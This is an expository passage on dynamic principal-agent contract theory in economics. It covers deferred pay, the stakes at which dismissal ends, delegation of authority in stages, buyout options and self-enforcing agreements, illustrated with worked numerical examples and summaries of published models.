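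The test is not the best possible contract, because an agent that reaches the quota of 78 successes early can stop trying until the review ends, and one that has fallen too far behind has no reason to keep trying. Radner suggests giving the agent a share of the proceeds from extra successes and making the penalty longer when it misses the quota by more. His proof also requires luck to be independent from one period to the next. If the agent learned something at the start that affected every later result, such as that the tasks were unusually hard, the proof would not hold in general.

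### How fast the gap closes

Radner's theorem does not tell a principal with a given discount factor how large her shortfall will be. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, work out how quickly it shrinks. In a standard repeated problem with a risk-averse agent and effort that can vary continuously, the principal's shortfall per period is approximately

(1 − *d*)/*d* × (marginal cost of effort)²/(informativeness of results) × half the curvature of the frontier,

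where *d* is the discount factor. The frontier shows the most the principal can get for each level of the agent's utility, and its curvature measures how costly it is for her to let that utility vary. If *d* rises from 0.95 to 0.995, the shortfall falls to about a tenth. When the frontier has corners, as it can when the parties have only a few possible actions, the shortfall depends on the square root of 1 − *d* and falls only to about a third.

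The principal could also keep results secret during a long review, so that the agent doesn't coast or give up. In the standard problem, she gains almost nothing from this if both sides are patient. Pooling results makes the test more accurate but requires larger rewards and punishments, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the frontier has corners, she gains somewhat more, but not enough to change the basic rate. She therefore loses little by updating the agent's stake after every result instead of using a long secret test.

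This holds for relationships that really repeat. Sugaya and Wolitzky contrast them with a model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1987), in which the agent works for many periods but consumes only once, at the end. In that model, a long test can approach the first-best if its results are hidden from the agent, but if the agent sees them along the way, a gap remains however long the project lasts.

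### The stake at which failure no longer threatens the job

An agent without wealth raises a separate problem, because the contract cannot punish it until it has something to lose. In the running example without discounting, each success adds 12.5 to the agent's stake and each failure removes 12.5. With a discount factor *d*, any part of the stake that the principal does not pay out has to grow by a factor of 1/*d* by the next period to keep its value. After a failure, a stake of *W* therefore becomes

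(*W* − 12.5)/*d*.

This is at least as large as *W* if

*W* ≥ 12.5/(1 − *d*).

At *d* = 0.95 the threshold is 250. A failure cuts a stake of 250 to 237.5, and one period's growth brings it back to 250, so no run of failures can lead to the agent's dismissal. After a success the agent is owed 262.5, of which the principal needs to hold back only 237.5, so she pays out 25 at once. From then on the agent receives the ordinary bonus of 25 for each success. That bonus leaves it a rent of 12.5 per period forever, which is worth 250.

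The enterprise is worth 35/(1 − *d*), or 700. The agent therefore has to hold a little over a third of that value before effort is permanently secure. Greater patience does not lower this share, because the threshold and the value of the enterprise rise in proportion.

The principal could give the agent the full stake of 250 on the first day. Effort would be efficient from the start, but she would keep only 450, less than the 500 she would get by never paying for effort. She does better to start with a low stake and let the agent earn the rest. At the minimum stake of 12.5, a single failure would end the job. If she cannot replace the agent and *d* = 0.95, her best starting stake is about 24.4, just enough for the agent to survive one early failure. This costs her 11.9 more than the minimum but cuts her expected loss from dismissals from about 20 to about 2. Starting at 24.4, the agent can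 reach 250 with twelve successes in a row, or in about fourteen periods with an average record.

| Discount factor | Value of the whole enterprise | Stake at which dismissal ends | Best starting stake | Principal's expected gain | Share of the first-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 350 | 125 | 12.5 | about 328 | 94% |
| 0.95 | 700 | 250 | 24.4 | about 674 | 96% |
| 0.99 | 3,500 | 1,250 | 24.9 | about 3,463 | 99% |

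(The calculations assume that the principal does without effort after a dismissal. If the stake falls between 0 and 12.5, a fair lottery either restores it to 12.5 or ends the job.)

As patience increases, the principal's shortfall from the first-best grows from about 22 to 37, but the value of the enterprise grows much faster. She comes close to the first-best in relative terms because the difficult early stage becomes a small part of a long relationship.

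### Ownership or closure

In a family of corporate finance models, an entrepreneur without money runs a firm for a wealthy investor and can secretly divert cash, which is formally equivalent to shirking. Gian Luca Clementi and Hugo Hopenhayn (2006) study how much the investor should put into the firm over time. Peter DeMarzo and Yuliy Sannikov (2006) solve a version in continuous time, and Bruno Biais and co-authors (2007) connect the continuous-time contract to models with separate periods. According to *Stairway to Heaven or Highway to Hell* (Krishna and Taylor, 2011), the investor in these models motivates the entrepreneur entirely through changes in promised value until the entrepreneur's stake reaches a threshold, and pays cash only after that. In financial terms, the firm has to repay its debt before it pays dividends.

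Krishna and Taylor, in work later published with Giuseppe Lopomo (2013), find a similar path in a different problem. Their agent privately learns its production cost each period, but its effort is not hidden. The principal decides how much the agent should produce. An agent with enough money could buy the business at the start.

Without that money, the principal faces Sappington's problem in every period, and again she asks for less output when the agent reports high costs. In a long relationship, she can also discourage false reports by changing what she promises the agent for the future. The larger the agent's stake, the less she has to restrict output. Once the stake is large enough, she asks for the efficient output whatever the agent's costs, and the agent becomes what Krishna and Taylor call a fully vested partner. If the stake falls too low, she replaces the agent. Krishna and Taylor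 prove that, with probability 1, the agent eventually either becomes fully vested or is replaced.

Their principal also gives the agent a positive stake at the start, as in the running example. They see parallels with franchises that let managers work their way to ownership, venture capital contracts, and new doctors or lawyers who hope to become partners. In each, two equally able people could end up in very different positions because one had a run of bad luck early on.

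Accidents lead to a similar contract when a firm can grow. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2009), in *Supplement to "Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard"*, consider a manager whose carelessness makes large losses more frequent. For each unit of the firm's size, an accident must reduce the manager's stake by at least the private benefit of carelessness divided by the increase in the accident rate. The gap of 25 in the running example is the same kind of ratio. Under their contract, the firm invests only when the manager's stake is large enough relative to the firm's size, and pays the manager cash only when that ratio is higher still.

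The early inefficiency takes a different form in each model. In the running example, the agent works as hard as it should but may lose its job through bad luck. In Krishna and Taylor's model the principal restricts output, and in Biais and colleagues' model the firm passes up investments. In all three, the principal accepts the loss because giving the agent a larger starting stake would cost her more than it saved.

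### When the agent dislikes risk

A large enough stake keeps a risk-neutral agent working efficiently, but a risk-averse agent with a large stake may stop working. *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal–Agent Problem* (Sannikov 2008) studies a risk-averse agent whose stake rises after good results and falls after bad ones. Pay and effort both end if the stake reaches zero. If the stake rises high enough, the agent retires on a constant income, because it takes more pay to induce effort as the agent gets richer. Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of its consumption, and working lowers its utility by 1. An agent that would otherwise consume nothing will work for 1 unit of consumption, but an agent that already consumes 100 will need 21 more, since the square root of 100 is 10 and the square root of 121 is 11.

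In *Is there a Golden Parachute in Sannikov's principal–agent problem?*, Possamaï and Touzi (2022) found gaps in the proof and showed that retirement with pay occurs only in certain cases. It never occurs if the first small amount of effort is no burden to the agent, or too great a burden. Risk aversion can therefore lead to retirement on a high stake, but does not always do so.

Pay should also be timed so that the principal's cost of giving the agent one more unit of utility is the same today as it is on average tomorrow. Sannikov credits this condition to a two-period model by William Rogerson (1985). If the agent's utility is the logarithm of its consumption, this cost equals consumption itself. An agent that consumes 100 today might then consume 120 tomorrow after a success or 80 after a failure, with equal chances. An extra unit of consumption is worth 1/100 to it today and about 1/96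 on average tomorrow, so it would like to save. But savings would soften the effect of a failure and weaken its reason to work. The contract therefore depends on the principal's ability to prevent or control saving.

In *Optimal Project Management*, Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka (2026) let the agent secretly save and borrow on the same terms as the principal, and assume that the agent's wealth does not affect its attitude to risk or effort. Fudenberg, Holmström and Milgrom (1990) showed that under these assumptions a series of short contracts does as well as a long one, because the agent can use its own savings to spread gains and losses over time. When the agent has no wealth or credit, a long contract does better, as the two-period running example showed.

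The project that Bonatti and colleagues study moves toward completion at a rate that depends on hidden effort, with random setbacks and advances along the way. The principal receives a fixed benefit when the project reaches its target, or a smaller salvage value if she abandons it. Because she has to compensate the agent for the risk that incentives bring, the best contract turns out to be the same as if she could see effort but each unit of it cost more, by a factor of

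1 + φη*r*σ².

Here φ measures the cost of effort, η the agent's risk aversion, *r* the interest rate and σ² the randomness of progress. The added term is the risk premium. The factor is 5 in the paper's illustrations, so hidden effort makes the principal act as if effort were five times as expensive.

Effort then stays below the first-best at every stage of the project, including just before completion. The principal also gives up on the project sooner after setbacks. Given the same luck, projects that succeed take longer than they would in the first-best, and some fail that would have been completed there. If the principal chooses the target, she sets a less ambitious one.

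However, hidden effort lowers the project's value by at most the risk premium multiplied by the difference between the benefit of completion and the project's first-best value today. If the premium is 0.1, completion is worth 100 and the first-best value is 60, the loss is at most 4. The loss vanishes if the agent becomes risk-neutral, progress becomes predictable, effort becomes easy for the agent, or both sides become perfectly patient. The agent's record never removes the loss, because an agent that can borrow freely never lacked a stake, and a larger stake would not make it more willing to bear risk.

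The agent may also be able to speed up the project secretly by raising the risk of a breakdown that ends it. The principal accepts this risk when the project is far from completion. When it is close to completion, under some further assumptions, she punishes breakdowns and rewards progress less, so effort drops suddenly when the contract changes.

### When the agent is less patient

Deferred pay becomes expensive if the agent discounts the future more than the principal does. Suppose the agent's discount factor in the running example is 0.9 and the principal's is 0.95. To postpone a payment of 1, the principal has to promise 1.11 next period, which costs her about 1.06 today. The stake at which dismissal ends is now 125, because the agent's stake has to grow faster. To keep the agent there, the principal would have to hold back 112.5 each period, whether the agent fails or succeeds, which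 would cost her 6.25 per period. That is more than half of what effort adds to the surplus, and most of this stake guards only against runs of failures that almost never happen. She does better to pay some of it out early and accept a small, permanent risk of dismissal.

Biais and colleagues also assume a less patient agent. In their model, the firm starts paying cash when the agent's stake reaches the level where one more unit of promised value would not increase total surplus.

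Selling the task to the agent does not always solve the problem either. In the one-period example, an agent that bought the task for 35 worked efficiently. *Is It Always Optimal to "Sell the Firm" to a Risk-Neutral Agent?* (Adams, 2004) shows that a sale can fail to produce efficient work over two periods. In its model, the agent chooses between a cheap action and a costly one that pays off only if conditions are favourable. The costly action also reveals whether conditions are favourable, which helps the agent choose in the next period. An impatient agent that owns the task puts too little value on this information.

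Suppose a success is worth 1 and the cheap action succeeds one time in five. The costly action costs 0.2, and conditions change between the periods with probability 0.1. A principal who does not discount wants the costly action whenever the chance of favourable conditions is at least 27 percent. An owner with a discount factor of 0.5 takes it only when that chance is at least 32 percent. To correct this difference, the principal has to pay the agent 2 more for a success than for a failure in the first period, which is twice what the success is worth. Adams suggests that stock options could do this in practice, if the share price reflects the future value of what the agent has done.

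Possamaï and Touzi prove that a principal who is much less patient than the agent can come as close as she likes to her first-best payoff. She can promise large payments in the distant future, which matter a great deal to the agent and very little to her.

### When results are weak or late

The agent needs a larger stake when results are a weaker sign of effort. Suppose a shirking agent succeeded 60 percent of the time instead of 50. The gap between the agent's payoffs from success and failure would have to be 33.3 instead of 25, and each failure would cost the agent 20. At a discount factor of 0.95, the stake at which the agent no longer risks dismissal would rise from 250 to 400, while the enterprise would still be worth 700.

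Breaking the work into smaller, more frequent steps does not necessarily bring a contract closer to the first-best. The discount factor between steps rises, but each result carries less information. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the outcome depends on the ratio of impatience to the precision of the results, and this ratio stays the same in the usual model of very frequent actions.

Delay weakens the threat of losing the stake. At a discount factor of 0.95, a stake that the agent would lose ten periods after shirking deters shirking only 60 percent as much as one it would lose immediately. The principal can offset this with a larger stake, and Inderst and Opp showed that later evidence may also be better. But waiting for that evidence costs the principal more if the agent is less patient than she is.

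### Conditions for approaching the first-best

| Condition | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|
| Both sides are patient | The early stage takes up more of the relationship's value. In the running example the principal gets 99% of the first-best at a discount factor of 0.99 and 94% at 0.90. |
| The agent is as patient as the principal | Holding back pay costs the principal money, so she pays some of it early and a risk of dismissal remains. An agent that owns the firm may still neglect its future. |
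| The agent has wealth, or has already earned a large enough stake | The principal has to give the agent a rent at the start. Bad luck can end the job, or she may restrict output or investment until the stake has grown. |
| The agent is risk-neutral | The principal pays a risk premium and asks for less effort. In some cases she eventually retires the agent on full pay. |
| The principal can control the agent's saving | She can no longer strengthen incentives by shifting the agent's consumption over time. If the agent can also borrow on her terms and its wealth does not affect its choices, short contracts do as well as long ones. |
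| Results are informative | Each failure has to cost the agent more, and the stake at which dismissal ends rises. |
| Results arrive promptly | The threat of losing the stake is weaker, so the stake has to be larger. |
| Luck is independent from one period to the next | A long review may mistake lasting bad conditions for shirking. |
| The agent expects the principal to keep her promises | Deferred pay and the threat of dismissal lose their force. |

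## Why hand over decision rights in stages?

The prospect of more decision rights, like the prospect of more money, can give an agent something to lose. Handing over control can also make the agent more willing to look for good projects, and it can show the principal what the agent does when she cannot overrule it. These effects do not guarantee that the agent's authority should grow steadily. In some models the agent's freedom shrinks over time, and in others it eventually either becomes complete or disappears.

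### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on information. A manager who has the final say but knows nothing about the options will often accept her subordinate's recommendation, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

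They argued that giving the agent formal authority increases its initiative but reduces the principal's control somewhat. *The Optimal Allocation of Power in Organizations* (Carbonara, 1999) builds on their model. The principal and the agent each look for a good project among many bad ones, and the project one of them likes best may be worthless to the other.

Suppose the agent's favourite project is worth 10 to it. Searching lowers the agent's payoff by 5 and always succeeds. The principal finds her own favourite 60 percent of the time, and the two favourites are the same project 70 percent of the time. If the principal keeps formal authority, the agent's search matters only in the 40 percent of cases where she has found nothing. Searching is then worth 4 to the agent on average, which is less than 5, so it doesn't search. If the agent has formal authority, it gets 10 by searching and 4.2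 on average by relying on the principal. Searching is then worth 5.8, which is more than 5, so the agent searches. The principal gets her favourite project 70 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when she keeps authority.

If the principal's and agent's favourites coincided less than 60 percent of the time, the principal would lose more from the agent's choices than she gained from its search. If they coincided more than about 83 percent of the time, the agent would stop searching even with formal authority, because the principal's search would serve it nearly as well. Carbonara finds the same pattern when the principal also chooses how hard to search. The principal delegates tasks on which their interests agree moderately. When their interests agree closely, she can keep formal authority and still leave most of the searching to the agent, because an agent she rarely overrules has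 enough reason to search.

### Authority that grows as the agent learns the job

Carbonara finds that an agent's formal authority can grow over a long relationship, even though the principal knows the agent's ability from the start and does not need to build trust. The agent learns by working, so its effort today lowers its costs in every later period. Early on, it has many periods to benefit from those lower costs, so it works hard without much authority. Near the end, it has little to gain from learning, so the principal has to motivate it with more authority.

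Suppose each search in the example also saves the agent 0.25 in every later period of a ten-period career. To an agent without formal authority, a search in the first period is then worth 4 plus nine savings of 0.25, or 6.25, more than its cost of 5. The agent will search without formal authority in the first six periods but needs it to search in the last four.

The same forces can also lead the principal to take authority back. On tasks where the two favourites are the same 90 percent of the time, the agent needs formal authority in the seventh and eighth periods. In the last two periods, it relies on the principal's search whether or not it has authority, so she has no reason to delegate. Carbonara describes cases in which delegation first expands and then disappears, and others in which it shrinks from the start or never begins.

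The growth of authority also depends on how learning enters the model. Carbonara assumes that past effort saves the agent a fixed sum in each later period, regardless of its effort then. Suppose instead that each search lowers the cost of every later search by 0.25. A search in the first of ten periods then costs 5 but saves 2.25 over the next nine searches, for a net cost of 2.75. A search in the tenth period saves nothing later, but the nine earlier searches have reduced its cost to 2.75. Without discounting, the agent therefore needs the same incentive throughout. If it discounts the future, it needs a stronger incentive at the beginning than at the end. Learning on the job is therefore a weaker reason for gradual promotion than the model suggests.

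### Control as pay

The principal can also reward the agent with control instead of a bonus. In the running example, the agent has to receive 25 more for success than for failure. The principal could provide this reward through periods of discretion, in which the agent may choose the projects it likes. If each period is worth 5 to the agent and costs the principal 2, she can provide the 25 with five periods at a total cost of 10. If each period cost her more than 5, cash would be cheaper.

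For the task worth 50, rewarding the agent with control instead of cash lowers the reward's expected cost to the principal from 22.5 to 9. She keeps 36, compared with 22.5 if she pays in cash and 25 if she does without effort, so she now chooses to reward effort. The agent still earns a rent of 12.5, but the principal gives up less to provide it. If she could see effort, she could reward it with two periods of discretion and keep 41.

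Bird and Frug (2016), in *Dynamic Nonmonetary Incentives*, work out how a principal should reward an agent in this way. In their example, a mayor depends on a bureaucrat whose salary is fixed. Occasionally the bureaucrat can do something that helps the mayor but is a burden to him, such as easing an application for a project she wants. At other times he can benefit himself in a way that hurts her, such as by appointing an associate to a vacant post. She sees only what he does, so he can conceal opportunities to help her, but she can forbid him to use opportunities to benefit himself. She can commit to any rule for rewarding him.

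When all the rewards are alike, the best rule is to give complete freedom at once, for a limited period. If the mayor owes the bureaucrat 25, and vacancies worth 5 to him arise about once a month, she should let him fill every vacancy for about five months. Allowing him exactly five appointments would be worse. If vacancies came quickly, he would use up his five and she would have to forbid a sixth, losing a way to reward him. If they came slowly, she might still owe him most of the reward when she next needed a favour. Under a time limit, what she owes him at any date does not depend on how many vacancies have come up.

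In Bird and Frug's model, the principal rewards the agent as early as possible to leave room for future rewards, which is the opposite of deferring pay. She can pay a withheld wage later, but she can no longer give the agent a vacancy that has gone to someone else. Early rewards are possible because she observes each favour before rewarding it. If effort were hidden, she would need to keep something that the agent could lose after a bad result, and postponing the agent's freedom for that purpose would waste some of it.

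If some rewards hurt the principal more than others, she starts with the least harmful. As her debt to the agent grows, she also allows more harmful ones, even before she has promised all the less harmful ones, because this settles the debt sooner. When no new favours arrive, she withdraws the more harmful freedoms first. When her debt is large, she rewards only the most valuable favours, and later she may accept a favour like one she had turned down. Bird and Frug show that if she can also pay cash, she uses only the freedoms that hurt her less than paying cash would, and pays cash only when those are exhausted.

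### When nothing remains to withhold

Control differs from money in having a ceiling. At a discount factor of 0.95, discretion worth 5 a period is worth 100 if it lasts forever, and the principal cannot promise the agent more than that. (The stake at which failure no longer threatens the agent's job was 250 at this discount factor, so discretion could supply at most two fifths of it.)

Suppose the agent does four favours in quick succession, each lowering its payoff by 25. Each favour requires a longer extension than the one before, because later periods are worth less today.

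| Favours rewarded | Value the principal owes | Periods of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | about 5.6 |
| 2 | 50 | about 13.5 |
| 3 | 75 | about 27 |
| 4 | 100 | all future periods |

After the fourth favour, the principal has no more freedom to offer, and the agent will do nothing more for her unless she has another kind of reward. Bird and Frug prove that the agent in their model eventually reaches this point with probability 1. The bureaucrat ends up with complete freedom and stops looking for ways to help the mayor. The mayor accepts this outcome when she designs the contract because the favours are worth more to her than the freedom she gives up for them.

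The principal could do better if she knew which favours were available. She could then let the agent keep its freedom until the first time it refused one. In the example, an agent with freedom worth 100 would agree to this if favours that each reduced its payoff by 25 came up no more than about once in seven periods. Giving the agent permanent control therefore ends its incentives only if the principal cannot take control back, or cannot tell a refusal from a lack of opportunity.

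### Freedom that ends in one of two extremes

*Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015) studies a setting where the agent's freedom can end in complete success or complete failure. In each period the principal can supply a good that the agent always wants. Patients, for example, like a nurse's attention whether or not they need it. The principal wants to supply the good whenever its value to the agent exceeds its cost, but not otherwise. She never learns that value, even afterwards, and cannot use money, but she can commit to a rule.

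The best rule gives the agent a budget of units that it may claim without explanation. Claiming a unit reduces the budget, and going without sometimes increases it. Suppose the good costs 2 and is worth 1 or 3 to the agent, with equal chances each period, and the discount factor is 0.9. Receiving the good every period would be worth 20 to the agent. If its budget is worth 12, the budget must fall to about 11.1 after a claim and rise to about 12.2 without one. These changes make an agent that values the good at 1 just willing to wait. If the budget is worth only 8, it falls in both cases, to about 6.7 after a claim and about 7.8 without one.

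A budget below 10 therefore shrinks no matter what the agent does, while a large one can grow until it reaches the ceiling. At first the agent claims the good only when it is worth the cost. Eventually the principal either supplies it in every period or never supplies it again, and the agent's requests no longer matter. Guo and Hörner point out that the reverse happens in a model by Marco Battaglini (2005), where the parties can use money, and decisions become more efficient over time.

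Their principal and Bird and Frug's can both keep promises they would later prefer to break. *The Burden of Past Promises* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2014) studies an owner who cannot keep such promises. She benefits from delegating only if her employee chooses her preferred project, and she cannot see whether that project is available. If he chooses another project, she cannot tell whether he was serving himself or had no alternative. In the best arrangement the two can sustain, the firm is flexible at first and becomes rigid later, and its profits fall. The firm can become rigid in more than one way. For example, the employee may become entrenched and choose his own favourite project in every period.

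*Repeated delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2020) reaches a different result for an agent that knows how good each project is but is too keen to spend the principal's money. In each period, the principal either lets the agent decide or freezes all projects. She can reward it for passing up a bad project today by letting it carry out some bad projects later, but she cannot credibly promise to do so forever. The agent starts with a flexible budget and inevitably loses autonomy. As the organisation matures, it earns less revenue but a higher return on what it spends.

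| Model | What the principal cannot see | What she can promise | What happens to the agent's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and Frug | Which favours and rewards are available | Anything | Grows with each favour, shrinks while the agent does none, and ends complete |
| Guo and Hörner | How much the agent values the good | Anything | Rises and falls, then becomes complete or disappears |
| Li and colleagues | Whether her preferred project is available | Only what she will later want to honour | Flexible at first, then rigid in one of several forms |
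| Lipnowski and Ramos | How good each project is | Only what she will later want to honour | Shrinks |

In all four of these models, the principal rewards good conduct with freedom that she would rather not give, so the reward makes later decisions worse for her. A principal who can pay cash can avoid some of that loss. None of the four is a pure hidden-effort model, and none gives the agent steadily more freedom.

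### Learning from how the agent uses control

Handing over control can also reveal an agent's hidden type. In *Transferable control*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (2003) consider a principal who can hand over control but cannot commit in advance to doing so. For example, a French president cannot bind himself by contract to keep a prime minister, though he is unlikely to dismiss one he has just appointed. A bank can withdraw a credit line, but until it does, the customer decides how to use the money.

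In the model, a project has a design stage and a completion stage. The agent is either good or bad, and the principal doesn't know which. Suppose she gains 20 by completing the project with a good agent and loses 40 with a bad one. Whoever controls the design can make it serve either the project or the agent. If a bad agent designs the project for its own benefit, it gains 8 and the principal loses 10. A bad agent also gains 4 if she completes the project. A good agent is willing to cooperate so that the project goes ahead.

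If half of all agents are bad, a principal who learns nothing about her agent expects to lose 10 by completing the project, so she cancels it and gets 0. If she hands over the design, a good agent cooperates and a bad one serves itself, because it prefers 8 now to 4 later. She completes the project only after a cooperative design and expects 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. Handing over the design gives her more than cancelling as long as fewer than two thirds of agents are bad.

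The principal could do better if a contract could bind her to transfer control. She would ask the agent for its type and promise a 50% chance of controlling the design if it admitted to being bad. That chance is worth 4 to a bad agent, as much as it could gain by lying, so it would tell the truth. Her expected payoff would be 7.5. Without a binding contract, she would have no reason to give the agent control once it had admitted to being bad, and a bad agent that foresaw this would claim to be good. She therefore has to hand over control first and learn from what the agent does with it.

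The principal must be unable to take control back too soon. If she could overrule a selfish design, a bad agent would expect to gain nothing from it, so it would cooperate, wait for the project to go ahead and reveal nothing about itself. Information can make a transfer hard to reverse. An agent with formal authority has little real authority until it knows which designs would benefit it, and once the principal has told it, she cannot make it forget.

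If the design consists of many small decisions, the principal can limit her losses from the test by handing over only some of them. In the example, half is enough. A bad agent then gains 4 by serving itself, which is just enough to make it do so now and reveal itself rather than wait, and the principal again expects 7.5. If the relationship had a 40 percent chance of ending before completion, a bad agent would have less reason to wait, and 30 percent of the decisions would be enough. This is a reason to delegate in stages, and the first stage should transfer the smallest amount of control that a bad agent would misuse.

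The test works only because a bad agent prefers what it can take now to what it could get by waiting. If it gained 12 from completion instead of 4, it would cooperate at the design stage and the principal would mistake it for a good agent. This problem is more serious when an agent has hidden hostile aims. If a good agent gained more from completion than a bad one and had enough money, the principal could charge a fee that only a good agent would pay, and she would not need to give up control.

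The principal may also use the agent's decisions to learn about the work. In *Information Acquisition in Repeated Relationships* (Gautier and Paolini, 2005), a better-informed agent makes one decision, and the principal learns something from it that helps her with the next. In the paper's example, she delegates only if the relationship lasts more than one period.

### When the principal should keep the choice

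*Delegation and Incentives* (Bester and Krähmer, 2008) seems to contradict all of this. It adds a choice of project to the standard hidden-effort model. Either the principal or the agent chooses the project, and the agent then decides how hard to work. When the agent has limited liability, delegation is never optimal in this model.

Because the agent knows which project it will be working on before it chooses its effort, a principal who keeps authority can take its motivation into account when she picks the project. Suppose success in her favourite project is worth 100 to her, and effort costs the agent 10. Success in another project is worth 90, but effort costs the agent only 4 because it enjoys the work. With the usual success probabilities, she must offer a bonus of 25 to motivate effort on the first project and 10 on the second. She keeps 67.5 on average from the first and 72 from the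 second, so she chooses the project that the agent likes. Delegation could not improve on this, because for any bonus she can choose the project the agent would have chosen and get the same effort, or choose one that is better for her.

Limited liability matters because it reduces what the principal gains from promising the agent a project it likes. A wealthy agent, which earns no rent, would accept lower pay in return for such a project. The principal might switch to the project she prefers after signing, but delegation can protect the agent against that. If the agent has no wealth, she can't reduce its pay in return for a project it likes without weakening its incentive to work.

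The argument also requires the principal to know as much about the projects as the agent does. In Aghion and Tirole's model she doesn't, and delegation gives the agent a reason to learn more about them. In Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey's model she knows the projects but not the agent, and she can learn about the agent only by giving up control.

Repetition alone would not overturn Bester and Krähmer's result. It would give the principal a reason to reward success now with projects the agent likes later, if she gives up less that way than by paying cash. But if she could commit to such rewards and recognise the right projects, she could choose them herself. Bird and Frug's rule stays the same if the principal, instead of the agent, sees which rewards are available, because the prospect of favourable decisions motivates their agent whoever makes them. Repetition makes delegation itself valuable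 when the agent's choices reveal something, when the agent knows things the principal doesn't, or when taking back control is harder than breaking a promise.

### Options to buy the enterprise

A transfer of control can end with the agent owning the enterprise, and the possibility of a sale can motivate the agent before any sale takes place. In *Resolving Double Moral Hazard Problems with Buyout Agreements* (1991), Joel Demski and David Sappington studied a principal and an agent who both contribute effort, one after the other. The principal can see what the agent has done but cannot prove it in court. The contract lets her require the agent to buy the enterprise at a price fixed in advance.

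In the running example, suppose the principal pays the agent a wage of 10 and may then sell it the task for 40, before either knows the result. She keeps the task if the agent has worked, because it is then worth 45 on average, and sells it if the agent has shirked, because it is then worth only 25. A shirker ends up with 10 + 25 − 40 = −5, while an agent that works gets 10 − 10 = 0. The agent therefore works, the sale never happens and the principal keeps the whole surplus of 35. Since she still owns the task, she has full incentive to put in her own effort afterwards. The arrangement can also suit a risk-averse agent, because the agent's pay does not depend on luck.

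In *Sequential investments and options to own* (1998), Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt study two parties who invest in a joint enterprise in turn. The first party owns it initially, and the second has an option to buy it later at a set price. The second party will buy only if the first party's investment has made the enterprise worth that price, which gives the first party a reason to invest. After buying, the second party gets the full benefit of any further investment. Nöldeke and Schmidt show that such a contract can lead both parties to invest efficiently, even if the parties can renegotiate it.

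Both contracts require someone who can pay the price. In the running example, the lowest price that would deter shirking is 35. An agent that still had its wage of 10 would need another 25, which is twice the bond. It might be able to borrow that much against the task. Without credit, an agent with no savings could not pay, so the threat of a sale would not be credible.

The option also works only if the principal can observe effort. If she cannot tell whether the agent has worked, she doesn't know whether the task is worth 45 or 25, and she cannot limit the sale to agents who shirked. She could wait for the result and make the agent buy a task that has failed, but this would amount to a fine for failure, which an agent without wealth could not pay.

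## What if the principal cannot be held to its promises?

The more pay a principal defers, the more she gains by dismissing the agent or denying that it succeeded. A court can hold her to her promises if it can verify the results. Often both sides know how the work turned out, but neither can prove it. They then need a self-enforcing contract, which each side keeps without a court because it would lose more by breaking it.

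### How large a debt the principal will honour

Suppose the discount factor in the running example is 0.95 and no agent would ever work for the principal again if she defaulted. With success worth 50, she would still get 25 a period after defaulting, which has a present value of 500. With efficient effort the enterprise is worth 700, and she keeps what is left after the agent's stake, so she will honour a stake of at most 200. The agent needs a stake of 250 to be safe from losing its job over failures.

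| | Success worth 50 | Success worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the enterprise with effort | 700 | 1,600 |
| Value to the principal after a default | 500 | 1,000 |
| Largest stake she will honour | 200 | 600 |
| Stake at which dismissal ends | 250 | 250 |

More patience would not close the gap for the task worth 50, because the largest credible stake, 10/(1 − *d*), grows in proportion to the stake at which dismissal ends.

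The promise must also be credible on the day the payment falls due, when the principal has already had the benefit of the work. Take the task worth 100, with an agent that has earned permanent security and receives 25 for each success. The principal expects 67.5 a period if she pays and 50 if she defaults. Paying costs her 25 today and preserves 17.5 a period from the next period on, so she pays if

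17.5*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 25,

which requires a discount factor of at least about 0.59. On the task worth 50, the same bonus would leave her with 22.5 a period, less than the 25 she gets without effort, so she would not pay it at any discount factor.

She can still get effort on that task if she promises less security. Just after a success, the most she will honour is 190, because the 200 she would lose by defaulting is a period away. The agent's stake can therefore rise to at most 177.5. After a success at that level, she pays 21.4 in cash and keeps the rest in the account. After a failure, the stake falls to 173.7. The agent never becomes completely safe, but it would take 24 failures in a row to endanger its job. The principal's expected gain at the start is still about 674, as it was with full commitment, but this depends on her being patient and on a default ending all future effort. At discount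 factors below about 0.77, she cannot credibly promise enough to motivate any effort on this task.

### Why the terms move in the agent's favour

Jonathan Levin (2003) studied self-enforcing contracts between risk-neutral parties who can both make payments. The best such contract can stay the same in every period, and the gap between the highest and lowest pay cannot exceed the discounted future surplus from the relationship. In the running example, if the agent could post the bond of 12.5 every period, the bonus of 25 would be credible at any discount factor above about 0.71, even with success worth only 50. When the agent is too poor to post the bond, the principal must leave it a rent, which reduces her profit from continuing the relationship and so makes her promise less credible.

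*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) leaves out hidden effort and looks only at who can break an agreement. Both sides observe everything afterwards and have the same discount factor. The principal can refuse to deal with the agent at the start of any period, but once she makes an agreement for that period, she must honour it, including any pay due before she sees what the agent does. The agent can take the pay and shirk. Ray also assumes that the agent's temptation limits what the two can achieve, which rules out discount factors very close to 1.

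Under these assumptions, every efficient self-enforcing agreement eventually gives the agent the best terms it could have had from the start. Suppose producing *y* costs the agent *y*²/200, so the efficient output is 100. Neither side has an outside option, pay must at least cover the agent's effort cost, and the discount factor is 0.4. The principal's best agreement is then as follows.

| Period | Output | Pay | Agent's effort cost | Principal's profit |
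|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 13 | 13 | 38 |
| 2 | 80 | 32 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 onwards | 80 | 80 | 32 | 0 |

In the first two periods the agent works only because of what it will earn later. From the third period it earns 48 a period above its effort cost. This stream is worth 80, just enough to match the 80 the agent could take before walking away. The principal could offer some of this money earlier, but she loses nothing by waiting when both sides discount equally, and the promise of the same money discourages shirking in every period before she pays it. If the agent had held all the bargaining power at the start, it would have received the final terms immediately. An observer who sees only a mature relationship therefore cannot tell who had the power when it began.

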